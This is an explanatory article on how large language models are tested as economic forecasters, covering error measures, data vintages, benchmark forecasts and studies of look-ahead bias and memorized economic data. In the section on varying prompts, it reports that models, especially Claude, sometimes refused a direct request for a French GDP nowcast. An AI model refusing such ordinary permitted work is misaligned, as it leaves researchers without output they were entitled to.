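# Using large language models for economic forecasting: what the studies have found

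## What is being tested when a language model forecasts the economy?

Economic forecasting means estimating quantities such as inflation, unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) before official figures exist. Central banks need forecasts because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices, and governments need them to plan budgets. Most forecasters combine statistical models with judgment. Since 2023, economists and central banks have also been testing large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs.

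An accurate forecast from an LLM is hard to judge because the model could have produced it in more than one way. It may have extended a pattern in the data it was given, or applied general knowledge, such as that higher oil prices raise consumer prices. Its training text may also have contained the outcome, in which case the "forecast" is closer to recall. Only a test on outcomes that the training text could not contain rules out recall.

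### From a prompt to a number

An LLM processes text as tokens, short pieces that may be a common word, part of a rare one, or one or more digits. The user supplies a prompt, which contains the instructions, any data and any role the model is to play. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model may therefore produce a forecast of 2.1% as "2", then the decimal point, then "1". Many recent models generate a long passage of reasoning in the same way before they give the number.

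The picking step usually involves chance, which is why the same prompt can yield different forecasts. Suppose that after "2." the digit 1 has a probability of 50%, the digit 3 has 30% and the digit 4 has 20%. About half the runs will then give 2.1 and the rest will give something else. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the network's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

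$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of the digit 1 rises from 50% to 66%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 42%. As $T$ approaches zero the software always picks the most probable token, although rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied. Researchers often run a prompt many times and take the mean or median of the answers. The spread of the answers measures how unstable the output is, which need not match how uncertain the economic outlook is.

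Numbers are awkward for language models. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that developers design tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) around ordinary language, so two neighboring values may split in different places. One early method, LLMTime, puts spaces between digits to force a regular split, which makes the prompt longer. Even then, the network's internal representation may not preserve how close 2.9 is to 3.0. A poor forecast can therefore mean that the model misread the past values, failed to extrapolate from them, or both.

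Every LLM also has a knowledge cutoff, the approximate date when its training text ends. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 has no record of inflation in December 2025 unless the prompt supplies the figure or the model can search the web. The date is approximate because developers collect text from many sources at different times, and coverage of the last few months tends to be thin. Instructing a model to pretend that today is January 1, 2015 does not change its cutoff, because the instruction removes nothing the model has already learned.

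### The main ways of using one

The simplest method is direct prompting. The researcher gives the model a series, or only its name, and asks for the next value. Some prompts put the data in a question, while others, like LLMTime's, contain only digits for the model to continue.

In a variant, the researcher simulates a panel of forecasters using persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person, such as the chief economist of a German bank. The researcher collects one answer per persona and treats the answers as a survey. The forecasts may differ far less than the persona descriptions do, since one model produces all of them.

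LLM agents can take steps of their own before answering, such as searching the web or running a calculation. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, for example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each agent a strict definition of the target, including its unit and whether the change is over a month or a year, and let the agent decide when and what to search. Searching makes an agent less dependent on its training cutoff, but its accuracy then depends partly on what it finds.

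Developers pre-train time-series foundation models on many numerical series instead of text, from retail sales to electricity demand, so that the models can forecast a new series with little or no further training. These models use the architecture of LLMs. Chronos, one of the best known, divides the range of possible values into bins and treats each bin as a token. Time-series models cannot read a news report, but they are much smaller than the leading LLMs and are strong competitors on purely numerical tasks.

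Finally, an LLM can turn text into data for a separate forecasting model. It might score thousands of newspaper articles for whether they describe rising or falling prices, and the monthly average score then becomes a variable in an ordinary regression. The test in this case is whether the regression forecasts better with the text indicator than without it.

### Nowcasts, revisions and vintages

A forecast estimates a future period, while a nowcast estimates the current or just-ended period, for which statistical agencies have not yet published official figures. The best-known American nowcast is the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow*, a running estimate of GDP growth produced by a mathematical model with no subjective adjustment. Its estimates for a quarter begin about 90 days before the first official figure and change as monthly data arrive. For the first quarter of 2026, investingLive (2026) reported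 that GDPNow stood at 3.0% on March 2 and 2.1% on March 6. Two forecasters who answered four days apart that week had different data available, so they were not taking the same test.

The official GDP figure is also revised after it is first published. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate at about 60 days and a third at about 90. It then revises the figure every fall, and more thoroughly about every five years. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), published on April 30, put growth at an annual rate of 2.0%. This is how much GDP would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a full year, and it corresponds to growth of 0.5% over the quarter itself. Some of the estimate was guesswork, because for factory construction BEA had census data only for January and used a private firm's estimate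 for February and its own projection for March.

Four weeks later BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) cut the figure to 1.6%, mainly because of lower estimates of investment and consumer spending. On June 25 BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it to 2.1%, after new trade data lowered the estimate of imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. By September 30, the day of the annual update, BEA's third-estimate release for the second quarter (2026) showed first-quarter growth of 2.5%.

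Economists call each of these versions a vintage. The choice of vintage can change which forecaster was right. Fox Business' *US economic growth bounces back* (2026) reports that economists polled by the data company LSEG before the advance estimate expected 2.3%. That was 0.3 points too high against the April figure, 0.7 too high against May's, 0.2 too high against June's and 0.2 too low against September's.

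This quarter was not unusual. In *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*, BEA (2026) put the average revision between the advance and third estimates at 0.52 percentage points for 2000–2024. Revisions are larger over longer spans. BEA (2023) gave an average of 1.2 points, ignoring sign, between the advance estimate and the latest one. On November 25, 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

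Data vintages also matter for the inputs. A researcher who asks a model to forecast from the standpoint of May 2026 should supply 2.0% for the first quarter, the figure published at the time. Supplying 2.5% gives the model information from September.

### The forecasters to beat

An error of half a point means little until one knows what somebody else would have managed. The humblest rival is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

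$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the part the equation cannot predict. With $c = 1.2$ and $\phi = 0.4$, growth of 0.5% last quarter leads to a forecast of 1.4%, part of the way back to the long-run average of 2%. An ARIMA model adds past errors and changes in the series, and software can choose its exact form automatically. These models take little computation and are often very hard to improve on.

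A vector autoregression predicts several series together, each from the past of all of them. The number of coefficients is a problem, because seven series with four quarterly lags need 29 per equation and 203 in all, while forty years of data cover only 160 quarters. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) addresses this by starting from a simple assumption, typically that each series will stay near its last value, and moving the coefficients away from it only where the evidence is strong. Central banks use BVARs routinely, so beating one is a greater achievement than beating an autoregression.

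Human forecasts are collected in surveys such as the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) for the United States. The European Central Bank runs a survey of the same name for the euro area and published its latest round on October 30 (ECB, 2026). Analysts commonly read the SPF alongside other forecasts. In *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, Chinn (2026) plotted the SPF median with GDPNow, a Goldman Sachs estimate and the mean of a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the month before. Such a chart is useful, but the forecasts in it were made on different dates.

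Central bank staff also prepare forecasts for policy meetings, using large teams and a good deal of judgment. The Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts confidential for about five years. This is a problem for LLM research in particular because any comparison with the staff forecasts has to use periods that current models' training text covers thoroughly.

The consensus forecast, the median or mean of a professional panel's forecasts, is the hardest benchmark to beat for a figure that is about to be released. Zhao and colleagues use Bloomberg's consensus, taking the median of estimates from the final week before each release, and describe it as extraordinarily difficult to match. One reason is that the panel answers when nearly all the related data are out. Professionals do respond to such data; Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about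 the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate mattered most for their short-term revisions. Another reason is that panelists can use their employers' private information, while most of the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts use public data.

The rest is arithmetic. If $N$ forecasters make unbiased errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

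$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If a panel has 50 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average forecast is about 29% smaller than that of a single member, because averaging largely cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones. To beat that average, an LLM has to find something that most of the panel missed. Matching it is weaker evidence of skill if the model can search the web, because it can often find the consensus forecast there.

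The consensus also varies from one poll to another. For first-quarter growth in 2026, CBS News' *GDP rose at 2% annual rate in first quarter* (2026) cited a FactSet poll at 2.2%, while LSEG's figure was 2.3%. Economists define the surprise as the released figure minus the consensus, and often divide it by its usual size. The figure released that April was 2%, so the surprise was −0.2 or −0.3 percentage points, depending on the poll.

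### Measuring the error

Let $f_t$ be the forecast for period $t$ and $y_t$ the outcome. The two most common measures over $n$ periods are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |f_t - y_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (f_t - y_t)^2}$$

Both measures are in the same units as the series, here percentage points. Squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight. In the made-up year below, growth is steady for three quarters and then the economy shrinks in the fourth.

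| Quarter | Outcome (%) | Forecaster A (%) | A's error | Forecaster B (%) | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.2 | +1.7 | 0.1 | +0.6 |

Forecaster A has an MAE of 2.0/4 = 0.50 and B has one of 2.4/4 = 0.60, so A is more accurate by that measure. The squared errors add up to 2.92 for A and 1.46 for B. Dividing by four and taking the root gives an RMSE of 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B, so B is more accurate by RMSE. A's forecasts were nearly perfect until the downturn, the quarter that mattered most to a policymaker. B's were pessimistic all year and came closer in that quarter. Neither ranking is wrong, but reporting only one of them means choosing whether to be more lenient toward one large error or several moderate ones.

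Relative error usually means a forecaster's error divided by a benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the forecaster had the smaller error. With A as the benchmark, B's relative MAE is 1.20 and its relative RMSE is 0.71. Some papers use the term for the error as a share of the outcome, which can become very large when growth is near zero. A miss of half a percentage point is a 100% error if growth was 0.5% and a 12% error if it was 4.3%. All these measures apply to single-number forecasts, and probability forecasts need different scores.

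### Three kinds of test

What a low error proves depends on when the outcome became public.

| Test | When the outcome became public | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Before the researcher ran the test, often before the model's knowledge cutoff | Decades of outcomes, available at once | The training text may contain the answers |
| Post-cutoff test | After the model's knowledge cutoff | The original training text should not contain the answers | Few outcomes; cutoffs are approximate; a web search can find the answer |
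| Live test | After the researcher recorded the forecast | Nobody has the answer yet | Results arrive slowly |

Backtests are the standard tool for statistical models and work well for them, because a researcher can estimate an autoregression on data up to 2014 and be certain that it contains nothing from 2015. Nobody can do the same with an LLM that has already trained on text from 2015. The result is look-ahead bias, which is error in a backtest caused by the forecaster having information from after the forecast date. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Later information can enter through the inputs, as with a revised GDP figure or a misdated news article, or it can already be in the model's parameters from training. Careful use of data vintages prevents only the first.

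A post-cutoff test largely closes the second, if the stated cutoff is right and the model can't access later pages. But the researcher still knows the answers and can adjust the prompt, even innocently, until the results look good. A live test prevents such adjustment for each forecast once it is on record. Zhao and colleagues run a live test in which forecasting starts in the last week of the month being forecast and stops at the official release, so forecasts of March 2026 inflation ended on April 10.

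Live tests provide few outcomes for scoring forecasts. Thirty years of backtesting give 120 quarters of GDP growth, while a live test adds four a year. More frequent forecasts help less than they seem to, because an agent that updates every hour can produce over a thousand nowcasts of one quarter's growth, but all of them are scored against the same figure on release day.

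## How accurate do language models look when tested on past data?

Most early tests of LLMs as forecasters were backtests, because waiting for enough new outcomes would have taken years. The best-known ones cover US inflation, the expectations of investors and professional forecasters, and French GDP growth. They use models from 2023 to early 2025, which developers have since replaced, so their error figures don't show how well current models forecast.

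### US inflation, 2019–2023

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared inflation forecasts from Google's PaLM model with those from the SPF. They submitted their prompts on June 26, 2023, but each prompt gave PaLM an earlier date close to an SPF deadline, such as February 15, 2019. They told PaLM to assume it was that date, asked for its best forecast of year-over-year consumer price inflation in that quarter and each of the next four, and instructed it not to use any information that was unavailable to it at the time. PaLM's answers varied from run to run, so the economists collected 509 for each date and horizon and averaged them.

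The table gives the mean squared errors they reported and, in the last two columns, the corresponding RMSE.

| Forecasts | SPF, squared error | PaLM, squared error | SPF, RMSE | PaLM, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2019 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Made in 2020 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.72 |
| Made in 2021 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 3.87 | 2.69 |
| Made in 2022 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 1.69 | 0.77 |
| Made in 2023 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 1.73 |
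| For the current quarter | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.84 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Two quarters ahead | 4.94 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 1.55 |
| Three quarters ahead | 10.00 | 4.96 | 3.16 | 2.23 |
| Four quarters ahead | 13.79 | 7.87 | 3.71 | 2.81 |
| All | 5.70 | 3.02 | 2.39 | 1.74 |

PaLM's overall squared error was 47% lower than the SPF's. But the averages imply only 75 scored forecasts, and the 20 made in 2021 account for about three quarters of the gap. Inflation climbed far above the Federal Reserve's 2% target that year, while the SPF panel kept forecasting a fairly quick return to it. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici measured this tendency by regressing the change in a forecast from one horizon to the next on its level:

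$$f_{h+1} - f_h = \alpha + \beta f_h + \varepsilon_h$$

If $\beta$ is −0.5, a forecast that is one point higher for one quarter falls by an extra half point in the next. The average $\beta$ was −0.47 for the SPF and −0.01 for PaLM. PaLM's forecasts therefore stayed high once inflation was high, which helped their accuracy in 2021 but hurt it by early 2023.

The result also depends on the temperature setting. The main test used PaLM's default of 0.7. At zero, PaLM's squared error rose to 5.80, slightly worse than the SPF's, and at the maximum of one it was 3.22. Scoring the forecasts against the first published inflation figures made much less difference, with errors of 3.07 for PaLM and 5.76 for the SPF.

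Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici instructed PaLM to ignore information from after the date of each forecast. In a sample answer dated February 15, 2020, it predicted that inflation would edge up from 1.7% to 2.1% over the following year, with no sign of the pandemic. In one dated three months later, the forecast started at 0.6%. When the economists asked for the actual inflation rates instead, PaLM reproduced them closely for every quarter except the latest, the first of 2023. It gave different numbers when asked for forecasts, which they read as evidence that PaLM could limit itself to earlier information. They still call the forecasts "in-sample", the statistical term for predictions of data that went into building the model.

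The table's 2023 row rests on a single quarter, the only one that PaLM failed to recall. PaLM's forecast for that quarter missed by 1.7 percentage points, and the SPF's missed by 0.1. Over the other sixteen quarters, PaLM's current-quarter forecasts were more accurate than the SPF's, with an average squared error of about 0.23 against 0.31. One quarter is weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if memory had helped PaLM with the other sixteen.

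### Expectations from newspaper headlines

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bybee (2023) was more interested in whether an LLM's expectations resemble people's, including their mistakes, than in whether they are accurate. Bybee randomly drew 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave their headlines to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one at a time. For each headline, Bybee asked whether the news would increase or decrease a named series, such as the S&P 500 stock index or consumer prices, allowed "uncertain" as an answer, and requested a short explanation. For a 1989 headline about US access to Japan's mobile phone market, GPT-3.5 answered that share prices would rise because phone companies could grow, and that consumer prices would fall because of stronger competition.

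Bybee then combined each period's answers into a balance:

$$B_t = \frac{\text{increases}_t - \text{decreases}_t}{\text{increases}_t + \text{decreases}_t}$$

The balance excludes "uncertain" answers, so thirty increases and ten decreases always give 0.5. For consumer prices, 86% of answers were "uncertain", which left about 40 usable headlines a month. The balance shows direction but has no unit, so Bybee could correlate it with surveys but could not calculate a forecast error in percentage points.

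For the stock market, the balance closely matched human surveys. Its correlation was 0.59 with the return expectations of chief financial officers in a Duke University survey, and 0.35 with those of members of the American Association of Individual Investors. Earlier research found an average correlation of 0.43 among human surveys of this kind.

The match with the SPF was weaker. Across 13 economic variables, the balance's correlation with the level of SPF forecasts was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its correlation with revisions, the changes in those forecasts since the previous quarter, was 0.26 overall, 0.34 for consumer prices and 0.33 for GDP growth. A stronger correlation with revisions is plausible, since headlines mostly report changes and seldom give the level of inflation.

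The generated expectations also showed some well-known human errors. Investors tend to expect high returns after share prices have risen. GPT-3.5's balance had a correlation of 0.32 with the market's return over the previous 12 months, compared with 0.17 for the survey of individual investors. High expectations tended to come before low returns, as they do in the surveys. In an account published by Chicago Booth, Bybee traces part of this to the model's explanations, which don't account for the fact that good news about profits should raise share prices immediately rather than later.

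Professional forecasters have the opposite habit of underreacting to news. Suppose news justifies raising an inflation forecast by 0.5 points and the panel raises it by only 0.2. The outcome will then tend to exceed the new forecast by 0.3 points, an error in the same direction as the revision. The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko look for this by regressing errors on revisions:

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

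Here $F_t x_{t+h}$ is the forecast of $x$ made at time $t$ for $h$ quarters later, and a positive $\beta$ indicates underreaction. Bybee replaced the revision with GPT-3.5's balance. The correlation between this balance and the SPF's errors was small but statistically significant, at 0.14. The professionals' forecasts tended to be too low when GPT-3.5's answers to the headlines leaned toward "increase".

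Chaudhry (2025) pointed out in a discussion of the paper that these correlations do not show how the model arrives at an expectation. In the textbook account, a forecaster with a prior expectation $\bar{x}$ who sees a signal $s$ updates it to $\theta s + (1-\theta)\bar{x}$, and underreaction means that $\theta$ is too small. Chaudhry suggested finding GPT-3.5's prior by giving it celebrity gossip and removing the "uncertain" option, so that any lean toward "increase" could not come from the news.

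Bybee checked for memorization with articles published between September 2021 and March 2023, after GPT-3.5's training text ended. The correlations persisted, although this period contains only 79 weekly readings of the investor survey and five quarters of the SPF. An earlier draft, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), also reasoned that if GPT-3.5 were drawing on later data, its answers should follow actual outcomes more closely than SPF revisions, and they did not. Bybee also argues that look-ahead bias would make expectations more rational, and so would make human-like errors harder to find. That argument is a reasonable defense for a study of errors, but not for a study whose main finding is accuracy.

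### French GDP in calm quarters and in the pandemic

*LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth* (André, Bessec and Goulby, 2025) tests LLMs against the models that the Banque de France, the French central bank, uses for its nowcasts. The latest version is from September 2025, and a University of Vienna (2026) notice for an April talk gives the same conclusions.

André and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate French growth in every quarter from 2010 to 2023, without giving them any data. Each prompt set a date and told the model to ignore anything later. The researchers collected three nowcasts per quarter, each dated just after the end of a month and one day before the Banque de France released its business survey and nowcast. They took the median of each model's answers (50 for Gemini and 10 for each of the others) and compared it with the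 first published growth figure.

The simplest benchmark was an autoregression. The Banque de France's MIBA model adds answers from its monthly survey of manufacturers. After the first month of a quarter its equation is

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \beta_1 D_t + \beta_2 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $D_t$ is the change in deliveries and $P_t$ the change in production that firms expect. A second model, MF3PRF, condenses 60 monthly series, including industrial production, employment and share prices, into a few factors, with the most weight on series that move with GDP. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of quarterly growth.

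| Forecaster | Month 1, without 2020–21 | Month 3, without 2020–21 | Month 1, all quarters | Month 3, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.308 | 0.308 | 3.412 | 3.412 |
| MIBA | 0.192 | 0.170 | 2.992 | 2.892 |
| MF3PRF | 0.177 | 0.170 | 2.648 | 3.021 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.212 | 0.200 | 1.022 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4o | 0.220 | 0.189 | 1.228 | 0.523 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.215 | 0.205 | 4.617 | 3.668 |

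Outside the pandemic years, both central bank models beat all three LLMs, but by less than 0.05 points. The LLMs' errors were about a third smaller than the autoregression's, even though the LLMs were given no data. The gap between the LLMs and the central bank models was smaller in recent years. For 2017–2023, again excluding the pandemic, GPT-4o's month-three MAE was 0.121, between MF3PRF's 0.116 and MIBA's 0.125.

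The order reverses for GPT-4o and Gemini when the pandemic is included. Eight quarters dominate these averages. The published figures imply that the typical month-three error in those quarters was about 7.6 points for MIBA and 1.3 for GPT-4o. An LLM can connect news of a lockdown with a collapse in output, while MIBA's equation has no term for lockdowns. But Claude did worse than even the autoregression, so not all LLMs forecast well in a crisis.

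There are also reasons to discount the success of the other two models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They beat MIBA and MF3PRF, but neither was in use during the pandemic. The Banque de France had switched from MIBA to a dashboard of high-frequency data, and MF3PRF did not exist yet. GPT-4o and Gemini had also trained on text from after 2020, which would have included accounts of how far lockdowns reduced output.

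### Varying the prompt, the language and the model

André and colleagues repeated the test with changes to the prompt, leaving out 2020 and 2021. Asking for a short justification changed the RMSE by at most 6%. They also asked for a story in which François Villeroy de Galhau, the governor of the Banque de France, presents the forecast in a speech. This narrative prompt made little difference over the whole period, but it raised GPT-4o's RMSE by 14% to 21% in 2017–2023. Pham and Cunningham had earlier found that narrative prompts improved ChatGPT's forecasts of inflation and unemployment. In the French test, their main benefit was to prevent refusals, since the models, especially Claude, sometimes declined to answer the direct question.

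André and colleagues conclude that all three models do better in English than in French, but nearly all of the effect comes from Claude. Over the full period, prompting in French multiplied Claude's RMSE by 3.6 to 6, while Gemini's changed by −3% to +10% and GPT-4o's by −5% to +7%. They attribute the effect to the models being trained mainly on English text, but this does not explain why Claude differs so much from the other two.

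The model version could matter more than the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, had an RMSE almost three times as high as GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 7% to 18% worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by MAE. Temperature had almost no effect on Gemini, whose month-one RMSE was 0.211 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.213 at 1.5. This is consistent with the PaLM result, because PaLM's advantage disappeared at temperature zero, which the French test did not include.

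The prompts also asked for a confidence score and the probability that GDP would shrink. Average confidence was about 60 out of 100, and it fell around the eurozone crisis, the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. The contraction probabilities identified quarters in which GDP fell by more than 0.1%, most successfully with GPT-4o, but were less reliable for smaller declines. They were also more consistent across prompts and model versions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the confidence scores. The confidence scores may therefore depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the state of the French economy.

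### Checking for leaked information

As one of several checks for look-ahead bias, André and colleagues counted words in the explanations that came with the nowcasts. Explanations dated December 2019 and January 2020 mentioned strikes and protests, and words such as "lockdown" spread only from February, as they did in the French business newspaper *Les Echos*. The models were therefore not openly citing future events, but knowledge of those events could still have lowered their growth figures without appearing in the explanations.

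A second check compared the LLMs' forecasts with both the first releases of growth figures and the latest revisions. Their RMSE was 56% to 83% higher against the latest revisions. The authors argue that a model with hindsight would have come closer to the revised figures. But the press mostly reports first releases, so a model that had memorized old news stories would also come closer to the first releases.

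They also added the four quarters of 2024, and the averages barely changed. Four quarters have little effect on an average over 48 quarters, so 2024 is more informative on its own. The published figures imply a month-three error that year of about 0.2 points for each LLM and for MF3PRF, and slightly more for MIBA, which is roughly a tie. But the LLMs' stated knowledge cutoffs run from June to October 2024, which leaves each with at most three unseen outcomes.

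The last check estimated the econometric models on data through 2023, so that they had some hindsight too. MIBA's month-three RMSE improved to 0.161, widening its lead. MF3PRF's worsened to 0.210, and it fell behind all three LLMs. Estimating a handful of coefficients on later data gives a model much less hindsight than training it on news reports of the outcomes.

### What a good score can establish

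Look-ahead bias usually makes forecasts look more accurate than they would otherwise, so a poor backtest score is easier to interpret than a good one. GPT-4o did not beat MIBA in ordinary quarters even with the possible benefit of hindsight, so it probably would not have done so without it, at least when given no data. By contrast, PaLM's forecasts for 2021 may have been better than the SPF's because the model gave more weight to recent inflation, or because its training text contained years of commentary on how long that inflation lasted.

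The same ambiguity affects comparisons between prompts. A prompt that lowers the error in a backtest may improve the model's reasoning or only elicit more memorized information, and the score is the same in both cases. André and colleagues cite a warning sign from a study that used GPT models to simulate the SPF's panelists, in which results were good for past years but less favorable in 2024.

A backtest can still show that a model follows a prompt, produces sensible numbers and responds to events in the right direction. But the better the model remembers the past figures, the less its accuracy reflects an ability to forecast. Zhao and colleagues think models have probably memorized the historical values of series such as GDP and consumer prices because they are so widely reported.

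## How much of that accuracy is memory of the answers?

Look-ahead bias is hard to spot when it comes from a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) illustrates this with a 2007 article about housing. A model whose training text ended in 2007 might call the article's tone optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. The article contains nothing from after 2007, so checking the inputs would not reveal the problem.

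The bias arises only in tasks where later knowledge could change the answer. Let $\theta$ be the actual model's parameters and $\theta_t$ the parameters it would have had if its training text had ended at date $t$. Let $\delta_\theta(Q_t)$ be the answer that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a task $Q_t$ set at that date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the task future-invariant if

$$\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t) = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$$

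The paper's rule of thumb for whether a task is future-invariant is to ask whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. Extracting a company's name or a reported figure usually passes this test, and so does counting words. Judging tone or importance does not. Even a task that looks like extraction can fail. When asked to list the risks that managers mentioned in a 2007 call with investors, a model that has read about the financial crisis may favor the ones that came true. By this rule, no forecast in a backtest is future-invariant, and neither was Bybee's question about whether a headline pointed to higher prices.

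### Why the output cannot separate skill from recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a backtest cannot reveal how well a model would have forecast without the later information. Suppose a researcher tells GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asks whether GDP growth in some quarter of 2015 was above 2.5%. GPT-4o answers "above", which is correct. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The researcher wants to know what GPT-4o would have answered if its training text had ended in 2010. No such version exists.
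2. The researcher can only observe the actual GPT-4o. Its parameters reflect text from after 2015, with or without the instruction.
3. Perhaps the 2010 version would also have answered "above", and the actual model followed the instruction and forecast well.
4. Perhaps the 2010 version would have answered "below", and the actual model recalled the outcome.
5. The researcher sees the same answer either way. Rewording the prompt only produces more answers from the actual model, and those fit both explanations too.

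Econometricians call a quantity non-identified when more than one value is compatible with the data. The proof assumes only that some setting of the parameters would produce each possible answer, which is hard to dispute for a network with billions of parameters. The problem disappears for outcomes after the real knowledge cutoff, because the researcher then wants to test the actual model.

A model might also give a wrong figure for an outcome it has memorized, because the prompt asks it to act as a forecaster of the time and its training text includes what forecasters were predicting. So in the earlier backtests, GPT-4o's narrow loss to the Banque de France's MIBA model in ordinary quarters does not strictly prove that it forecasts worse, and the human-like errors in GPT-3.5's expectations do not prove that it lacked hindsight.

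The conclusion is so broad because the proof assumes nothing about how the actual model's answers relate to those of the 2010 version. A researcher who assumes that hindsight rarely makes a forecast worse can still learn something from a poor score, but has to state and defend that assumption. The proof doesn't show that any particular forecast came from memory, or even that models remember economic data, so experiments have to test both.

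### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, naming only the series and the date in the prompt. They used the August 2024 version, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, along with the error from always guessing the series' average.

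| Series | Always guessing the average | GPT-4o, before cutoff | GPT-4o, after cutoff | Llama 3.1, before cutoff | Llama 3.1, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Inflation | 1.13 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.34 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 1.62 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o's figures cover 134 quarters of GDP growth and 405 months of each other series before the cutoff, starting in 1990, but only six quarters and 17 months after it. A small error does not prove recall for a slow-moving series such as unemployment, because repeating a recent value of 3.8% can be nearly right. Monthly changes in employment are better evidence because they vary more. GPT-4o's average percentage error for these changes was 0.00% for the 108 months before the cutoff and 97% afterwards.

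GPT-4o has also memorized inflation figures from outside the United States. Its average error was 0.06 percentage points for the euro area, 0.24 for Japan, 0.36 for Britain and 0.58 for China.

Given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, without the date, GPT-4o also named the correct month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines from after its training cutoff, those rates fell to 21% and 8%. Removing the date from a prompt therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the model from inferring it, although Bybee's single headlines would be harder to date.

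### Telling GPT-4o to stop at 2010

The paper's best-known result comes from giving GPT-4o a false knowledge cutoff of December 2010. Lopez-Lira and colleagues put the cutoff in the system message (the standing instructions that a developer sets), the user's message, or both. They asked the model for the earliest estimate of GDP growth in each quarter and counted how often its figure was on the correct side of 2.5%.

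| Where the 2010 cutoff appeared | Correct, 1990–2010 (83 quarters) | Answered, 2011–2023 | Correct, among those answered | MAE, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 50 of 51 | 98.0% | 0.05 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 18 of 50 | 66.7% | 0.61 |
| Both | 97.6% | 13 of 51 | 69.2% | 0.59 |

With the cutoff in the system message, accuracy was as high after 2010 as before. The paper compares this 98% with 40% for quarters after GPT-4o's real cutoff. Its table lists six such quarters, but six right-or-wrong answers cannot average 40%, so the score probably covers five, with two correct. So small a sample rules out a true accuracy of 98% but is compatible with anything from about 5% to 85%.

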